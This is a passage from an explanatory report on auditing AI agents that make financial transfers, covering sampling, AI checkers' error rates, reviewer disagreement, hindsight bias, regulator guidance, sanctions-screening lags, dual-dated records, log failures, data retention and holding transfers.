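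Random selection also has to cover the whole period. If she takes all 300 transfers from one Tuesday, the result applies only to that Tuesday. But a sample spread over the year can easily miss a short fault. If she drew 300 transfers from the whole year, she would have about a 0.6% chance of including at least one from the ten-minute outage, compared with 88% if she drew them all from the day it happened.

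She can reduce this risk by testing every transfer in some groups, such as those made during outages or those above £500,000. But because she didn't choose these groups at random, finding no violations in them doesn't let her assume the same of the other transfers. She still needs to test a random sample of those.

### Testing every transfer by machine

Auditors began to consider more frequent testing by computer well before AI agents existed. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) described a system built at AT&T Bell Laboratories for the company's internal auditors. The system gathered figures from large, paperless systems and compared them with what the auditors expected.

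Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, described software that could repeat daily the tests auditors normally did once a year, and alert an auditor only when something looked wrong. In a billing system, for example, it compared the amount billed with the amount received for billing, minus rejected items and adjusted for any change in the amount held over, and raised an alarm if the difference was too large. His team tried the software on two very large financial systems. He acknowledged that it probably cost more to set up than a traditional audit, and that most organisations probably lacked the data to decide when an alarm should sound.

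That system relied largely on totals from daily reports, but an auditor can now test individual transfers. The gateway in *VeriWeave Govern* ran 370 checks a second. At that speed, she could repeat the example firm's checks on a year's transfers in about 14 hours. Checking every transfer removes sampling error. For C2, she could report that the record contains no transfer above £1m, which is much stronger than reporting that fewer than 1% exceed that limit.

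Testing every transfer doesn't correct a mistake in the test, though. Suppose a programmer enters a bank and its subsidiary as two counterparties, although the firm's policy counts them as one. A client with £3m in each has an exposure of £6m, but the gateway calculates two exposures of £3m and approves both transfers. If the auditor reruns the firm's software on all 18 million transfers, these two pass again. She could catch the mistake by writing her own version of C3 from the policy and investigating every transfer on which the two versions disagree.

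A decision based on wrong data can also pass a rerun. If the gateway used an out-of-date bond price, the auditor can discover this only by getting a price from another source.

### When the checker finds nothing

C5 has no exact rule to rerun, so the auditor might use an AI model to check whether each transfer suited the client's mandate. Suppose the model misses 5% of violations and finds none in the whole year. It would have had a 95% chance of catching a single violation and, if its mistakes are independent, only a 1 in 400 chance of missing both if there were two. On these assumptions, a clean result from the model is much stronger evidence than a clean sample of 300.

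But its mistakes may not be independent. A checker that misses 5% of violations on average might miss one in 20 of every kind, or every violation of one kind and almost none of the others. If it can't detect excessive trading, it could pass all 500 of the retired client's costly fund transfers, and more transfers of the same kind would not make it more likely to catch one.

The 5% miss rate is also an estimate. If the auditor tests the model on 100 invented violations and it misses five, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. Reviewers may also dismiss some of its correct alerts. If they dismiss one in five, then even with a 5% miss rate, the model and reviewers together catch only 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of violations. If two violations occurred in a year, they would miss both about 6% of the time, so the auditor could not rule out two at 95% confidence even if they found none all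 year.

A clean result can be a reason to doubt the checker. If past reviews suggest about five violations a day, a checker that misses 5% of them would miss all five only about once in three million days. A day with no findings would more likely mean the checker had stopped working or some of its data hadn't arrived.

The firm could support a statement such as "our checker found no violations, and it caught 95 of the 100 that we planted to test it". It should also describe the kinds of violations it planted. These results wouldn't show that every transfer was suitable.

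### How far experts agree

In *From sample based testing to continuous assurance*, ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, recommends using AI to test large populations but says that subjective judgements "still belong to humans". People can consider information that a model misses, but they also disagree with each other.

In *An Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, Ashton (1974) asked 63 auditors to rate the strength of a company's payroll controls in 32 invented cases. The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was 0.70. When the auditors repeated the task some weeks later, the average correlation with their own earlier ratings was 0.81. That is fairly good agreement, but the auditors worked from short answers to the same few questions, while a client's mandate and finances leave more room for interpretation.

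Professionals in finance can differ much more. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a test at an insurance company in which underwriters separately set prices for the same invented customers. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, while the company's executives had expected about 10%. This suggests that the firm should measure disagreement among its own reviewers, because its managers may badly underestimate it. The figures don't predict how often reviewers would disagree about C5, because setting a price is different from deciding whether a trade was suitable.

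A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each assess the same 300 transfers and each mark 15 as unsuitable, but only five are on both lists. They agree on 280 of the 300, or 93%. If each had marked 15 at random, however, they would have agreed on about 90.5% anyway. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, adjusts for this:

(0.933 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.3,

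where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The disagreement also changes the estimated number of violations. The estimate is about 830 a day if the auditor counts only the five transfers that both reviewers marked, and about 4,200 if she counts the 25 that at least one marked. Testing more transfers won't show which figure is right.

Clearer criteria would probably help. For instance, the example firm could specify how much cash a retired client should keep available. But each exact rule it adds is another stand-in for C5.

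### Knowing how the decision turned out

An auditor who reviews a trade months later may know that the client lost money on it. That knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, and outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could pay for protection against a flood. Of those asked beforehand, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Others learned that the city had not taken it and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent, although both groups had the same evidence about the risk. Telling a third group to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

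Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge a decision. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Some reviewers saw the real outcome and others an invented one, with all other details unchanged. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

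If financial reviewers behave similarly, they could condemn sensible trades that lost money and excuse reckless ones that made money when they audit C5. To reduce this risk, the example firm could give reviewers each client's file as it stood when the agent acted, without later prices or complaints. The auditor should also select cases at random, because complaints mostly concern trades that went badly. Hiding the outcome won't always work, since a reviewer may remember that the market crashed the following week.

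### AI in the audit

Auditors have started to use AI for some of this work. When the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its first AI guidance (FRC, 2025) in June 2025, it said AI tools were moving "beyond experimentation" in certain audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. None of the firms formally measured how these tools affected audit quality. They mainly tracked how much staff used them, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*.

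PwC's *What if controls testing could be done* advertises software that tests controls in days instead of weeks. The claim may well be true, but PwC sells the software, and a faster test isn't necessarily more accurate.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) says that an AI tool may produce results for every item, but with weaker evidence about each one than a traditional test of a sample would provide. Auditors can still use such a tool if they don't overstate how convincing its results are and the audit as a whole meets the standards. At the example firm, a person might spend 20 minutes on each of 300 mandates, while a model reads all the transfers but misreads some clauses. The auditor would probably do best to use both and check the model's answers against the person's 300.

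The FRC also describes an example tool that assesses a company's controls one at a time and then combines the results. If nobody tells it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, it may rate the whole system too highly. The example firm's C1, C2 and C3 could each pass such an assessment even if one administrator could switch off all three. The FRC recommends testing tools on unusual cases as well as typical ones, and suggests that firms may need to reapprove a tool if an update materially changes its performance.

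Recent audit inspections provide little evidence about AI's effect on audit quality. According to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, PCAOB staff reported in October 2026 that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of the US firms they inspected in 2025. Wider use of AI might have contributed, but so might better training or closer supervision.

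AI can also make an auditor less independent. In November 2026 the FRC said that auditors who share insights from AI with the companies they audit can put their objectivity and independence at risk (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). It warned auditors not to overhype AI to sell extra services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*), but didn't ban them from using it. If the example firm's auditor recommended a new stand-in for C5 and the firm adopted it, she would be testing her own advice the following year.

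### Statements and evidence

Many firms will describe their controls without commissioning this much testing. EthicAI, a UK company that assesses how organisations govern AI, told the FSB that it sees a gap between what organisations attest to and what their evidence supports. Its *Response to Consultation* argues that the FSB's practices set the right standards but often don't explain how anyone could verify that a firm meets them. EthicAI wants assessors to identify the evidence behind each conclusion, so that a supervisor can see what they examined.

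EthicAI sells such assessments, so it benefits if regulators and clients distrust firms' own statements. It also gives no figures for how often it finds gaps or how large they are. However, it says that firms' internal auditors could carry out its recommendations, and it cites research by the UK's data protection regulator into recruitment software. EthicAI says this research found that organisations routinely described tools as support for human decisions when nobody was meaningfully overseeing them. Recruitment is a different industry, but a financial firm could make the same mistake.

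EthicAI also notes that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's management system and doesn't test whether the oversight of a particular model works. The example firm could have that certificate and truthfully state that a person reviews every transfer its gateway holds. But if the log showed that reviewers spent an average of four seconds on each, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that they had read the mandates.

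## Where real-time monitoring and later audit conflict

A gateway and an auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the same transfer even when both work correctly. A firm must also make choices that help one but hinder the other, such as whether to keep sending money when the log stops working.

### What the firm knew and what was true

Suppose the example firm also screens every payee against the UK Sanctions List, which names people and companies whose assets the government has frozen. The government adds a person to the list at 09:58. At 10:00 an agent sends that person £0.9m of a client's money. The gateway finds no match because the firm's software doesn't load the updated list until 10:05.

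The transfer met the rule "screen against the list we hold" but broke the rule "never pay a listed person". There is a good case for judging the firm by the screening rule, because no control can use information that hasn't arrived, and clients learn little about which firms are careful from a test that even the most careful firm will sometimes fail. But the listed person has the £0.9m whatever the firm knew. And if firms were judged only against their own copy of the list, a firm that updated its copy once a month would also pass.

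UK sanctions law imposes strict civil liability, so a firm can be fined even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules. For breaches since 15 June 2022, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) has to show only that a breach more likely than not occurred, according to its *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*. What the firm knew or suspected affects how seriously OFSI treats the case, and it still matters in a criminal prosecution. The maximum fine is £1m or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. A&O Shearman's *HMT consultation response on reforms to OFSI civil enforcement processes* reports that the government plans to raise this to £2m or the full value.

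OFSI's case against Deutsche Bank's London branch shows how it treats a payment made soon after a sanctions listing. At 11:00 on 29 June 2022, the UK announced sanctions on the owner of Okko, a Russian streaming company. The bank processed a payment of about £356,000 to Okko that day and another of about £279,000 four weeks later. Its screening supplier had loaded the owner's name but had no data linking the owner to Okko. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) records a £165,000 fine for the two payments, although OFSI found that the bank had no cause to suspect a breach. OFSI treated the timing of the first payment as mitigating and penalised it only because the second followed.

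Firth and O'Connor (2026), in *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions*, infer some tolerance for isolated failures at the moment of listing. The example firm might therefore avoid a fine if it reported its payment promptly, although it would still have broken the law.

#### Records with two dates

The firm can preserve both answers by storing with each fact the date it became true and the date the firm learned it. *Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005) calls these actual time and record time. Database researchers call them valid time and transaction time, and *Semantics of Time-Varying Information* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1996) calls a record with both "bitemporal".

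| Question about 10:00 | Answer from the records as they stood at 10:00 | Answer from the records now |
|---|---|---|
| Was the payee on the sanctions list? | No | Yes, since 09:58 |
| Did the gateway screen against the list it held? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the firm pay a listed person? | No | Yes |

A single date would mislead the auditor. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains that one date can't show whether the world changed after a decision or the agent's information was later corrected. If the firm kept only 10:05, the government would seem to have listed the payee after the payment. If it kept only 09:58, it would seem that the gateway failed to apply the list.

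*post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a database for AI systems, treats the date the system learned a fact as the one that matters for an audit, because an auditor can use it to reconstruct what the system would have answered at the time. That date is the right one for judging the agent, but OFSI also needs to know when the listing took effect.

Firms also need to record when each rule was in force. In *Quipu*, Brown (2026) tested a database that stores its old rules alongside its data, and changed one rule partway through the test. When rechecked, all 50 approvals made before the change passed under the old rule but would have failed under the new one.

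The example firm may not need such a database. Fowler points out that a detailed record of each calculation is often simpler, and the gateway already keeps the facts it used. The firm mainly has to add the two dates. When the new list arrives at 10:05, the firm's software can then recheck the roughly 240 transfers made since 09:58, find the £0.9m payment and alert staff. They can then ask the bank to recall it.

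### Reusing the gateway's code

An auditor who reruns the gateway's code repeats its mistakes, such as treating the bank and its subsidiary as two counterparties because a programmer entered them that way. In early 2023 Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments for a sanctioned man whose passport spelled his name differently from the sanctions list. HSF Kramer's *OFSI imposes monetary penalty for breach of financial sanctions* reports that the automated check raised no alert. A rerun would presumably have missed him too. OFSI halved the bank's fine to £160,000 because the bank's parent had reported the breaches, according to Mondaq's *OFSI fines the Bank of Scotland for sanctions breach*.

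Reusing the code does give the firm the one definite rule it needs to follow. Suppose the gateway converts a $1.3m transfer at the current exchange rate and gets £995,000, while the auditor's software uses the day's closing rate and gets £1,002,000. The transfer passes C2 at the gateway and fails it in the audit, though neither program has a bug. The agent couldn't have known the closing rate when it sent the money.

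Separately written software may also be less independent than it looks. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. At least two of their 48 versions failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

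Extra versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three versions, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. They found that voting among three versions gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all the versions. If the auditor uses AI to write her version of C3, she should therefore choose a different model from the firm's and work out the ambiguous parts of the policy herself.

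Someone then has to settle the disagreements. If the two versions of C3 differ on 0.1% of transfers, that is 50 a day, or about four hours' work at five minutes each. Many will probably have the same cause. Brown ran an outside checker on 56 decisions and found 168 discrepancies, all about whether the log must record that a rule didn't apply. The two systems' results always matched on whether a decision complied.

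The firm can get most of both benefits by rerunning the gateway's code to test the record and using the auditor's version to test the code. When the versions disagree, the manager responsible for the policy should decide what the policy means and amend its text before anyone changes the software. If the auditor adopted the gateway's answer each time, her version would gradually pick up the gateway's errors.

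### When the log fails

A gateway that waits for a sealed log entry before sending money can't send any when the log fails. If the gateway doesn't wait, a 20-minute log failure leaves about 700 transfers without a record. NIST's catalogue of security controls leaves this choice to each organisation and lists possible responses, including shutting the system down, overwriting old entries and ceasing to log.

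The best reason to halt when the log fails is that someone may have disabled it deliberately. A thief who can disable the log would do so just before taking the money. Continuing without the log could also break the law, since the firm must keep records of its securities orders.

On the other hand, halting transfers when the log fails delays clients, even though the gateway can still check each transfer. One client may need to pay for a house by noon, and another's broker may sell her investments unless she sends more collateral. If transfers continue without the log, the firm could still test C1 and C2 afterwards from its old approved lists and the bank's statement, but it might never recover the prices the gateway used for C3 or a reviewer's reasons for an approval.

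For a short failure with an unknown cause, halting most transfers is probably the better choice, because most can wait 20 minutes. A day-long halt would be much harder to justify.

With a second log, a firm faces this choice less often. If each log is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and they fail independently, both will be down at the same time for about 30 seconds a year. One faulty update could still disable both, so the logs should run in different places on different software.

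If both logs fail anyway, the firm could allow a short list of urgent transfers, such as a repayment to a client's own account or a payment due that day. A person would approve each one and record the details, and the firm would cap the total. Staff should agree on the list beforehand, because almost any transfer can seem urgent during a failure.

### How long to keep the record

An auditor would like the firm to keep every record, but the clients, payees and staff who appear in the records have an interest in having them deleted. The main rules set very different retention periods.

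| Rules | Period | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| UK investment rules | 5 years | Orders and transactions in financial instruments |
| UK money-laundering rules | Generally 5 years after the client relationship ends | Identity checks and supporting transaction records |
| US sanctions rules | 10 years | Transactions subject to US sanctions |
| EU AI Act | At least 6 months | Logs of high-risk AI systems |
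| UK and EU data protection law | No longer than necessary | Personal data |

Disputes are a strong reason to keep records for years. Deutsche Bank reported its payments in September 2022, and OFSI didn't fine it until April 2026. The UK's financial ombudsman can generally consider a complaint up to six years after the event, and sometimes later. A firm that deleted its logs after six months would have little evidence to offer in either case.

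Discarding details also limits what an auditor can test. Brown's database kept its verdicts on six refused changes but discarded the changes themselves. An auditor could confirm which rules had applied, but couldn't rerun the refusals to check whether they were right.

The case for keeping less is strongest for documents that an agent read but hardly needed. Suppose an agent looks through a client's emails to estimate how much cash she will need and reads one about her illness. The firm must by law keep the resulting order for five years, even if she asks the firm to erase it. Keeping the email that long would be harder to justify, and anyone who stole the log would also get the email.

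Dual-dated records can make this worse, because they preserve facts that the firm has since corrected. In the system described in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), deleting a memory marks it as closed but leaves it in the database. A client who asked the firm to erase her data might reasonably expect it to be removed.

The firm can reduce the conflict by giving each kind of record its own retention period. It might keep the transfer, the gateway's facts and the result for six years, but delete an irrelevant email within weeks. The tamper-evident log should contain only fingerprints of documents, so that deleting a document doesn't break the chain. If the firm encrypts each client's documents with a separate key, it can make forgotten backup copies unreadable by destroying that key. After a document is deleted, the auditor can still confirm that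 it existed but can't learn what the agent read in it.

### How long each transfer can be undone

A firm can rely more on later audit when it can still correct what the audit finds. The time available for correction varies enormously.

| Transfer | When it becomes hard to undo | What may still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Usually after about 120 days | Until then, the card issuer can reclaim the money for reasons such as fraud or undelivered goods |
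| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | The sender's bank can ask for the money back, if the recipient hasn't moved it |
| Securities trade | At settlement, normally two business days after the trade in the UK and one in the US | The firm can make the opposite trade at the new price |
| Blockchain transfer | After about 13 minutes on Ethereum or an hour on Bitcoin | The recipient can return the assets, and some issuers can freeze their tokens |

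The blockchain times are how long users typically wait to be confident that a transfer is permanent. The sender often loses control much sooner, once the network includes the transfer in a block.

The law protects settled securities trades to keep one firm's failure from undoing trades among many others. Under settlement finality, a transfer in a recognised settlement system generally stands even if one party then goes bankrupt. Before settlement, the two parties can usually agree to cancel the trade.

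These differences should decide where the firm puts its effort. A weekly audit can find a wrong card purchase with months left to correct it, so a light check before the purchase may be enough. The same audit would find a wrong blockchain transfer days too late. If the firm's log fails, it should halt blockchain transfers first. It should also give them priority for human review.

In Brown's design, a rule that sends an action to a person for approval must state how long the action remains reversible, and the request expires when that period ends. If the period is zero, the software refuses the action.

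Reversing a payment reduces the harm but does not undo the breach. If the bank recovered the £0.9m at 10:20, the listed person would no longer have the money, but the firm would still have paid her.

### Holding a transfer before release

The firm can briefly hold transfers that can't be undone and check them again before releasing them. With a ten-minute hold, the second check on the £0.9m payment would have run at 10:10, after the new list had arrived, and would have stopped the payment.

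A hold is worth its cost if

*p* × *V* × *u* × *c* > cost of the delay,

where *p* is the chance that the transfer is wrong, *V* is its value, *u* is the share the firm couldn't recover and *c* is the chance that the hold reveals the mistake. Suppose one transfer in 10,000 is wrong, the firm would lose 90% of a wrong instant transfer, and a ten-minute hold reveals half of the mistakes. For £0.9m, the expected saving is

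0.0001 × £900,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 = £40.50.

At 4% a year, a ten-minute hold costs the client about 70p in interest, so it is clearly worthwhile. A day-long hold would cost about £99 and save only £81 on average, even if it revealed every mistake.

Lost interest is often the smallest cost of holding a payment. If a client is buying £200,000 of a bond whose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the price typically moves about £690 up or down during an hour's wait. A client who misses the deadline for a house purchase could lose far more. The firm should therefore hold mainly large, irreversible transfers to new payees, and let clients mark urgent payments for immediate human review.

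The law also limits how long a payment provider can delay a payment. In the UK, a provider can delay a payment for up to four business days after receiving the instruction if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Because instant euro transfers must arrive within ten seconds, EU law requires providers to screen their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and bars them from repeating that screening for each instant transfer.

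A short hold also can't make up for slow data or slow staff. OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023) describes a case at Wise, a payments company. The UK listed the owner of a business customer at 11:05 one morning, but Wise's data supplier didn't add the name for almost 14 hours. At 04:20 the next morning, Wise's software raised an alert and blocked transfers from the account. It left the debit card active because so many alerts were false and Wise didn't want to cut off innocent customers. At 07:25 an employee of the business withdrew £250 in cash.

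OFSI didn't fine Wise, but it published the breach and called the card policy inappropriate. Greenberg Traurig's *UK OFSI enforcement underscores need for effective sanctions screening and controls* describes a similar case at Vanquis Bank, where a customer on the sanctions list withdrew £200 about an hour after the software flagged a possible match.

Wise now blocks cards as soon as it finds a possible match. Innocent customers can't use their cards until somebody clears them, which can take a while. At the time of the breach, staff escalated the alert on a Friday to a specialist team that didn't work weekends, and nobody looked at it again until Monday. Wise has since hired more staff and introduced weekend shifts.
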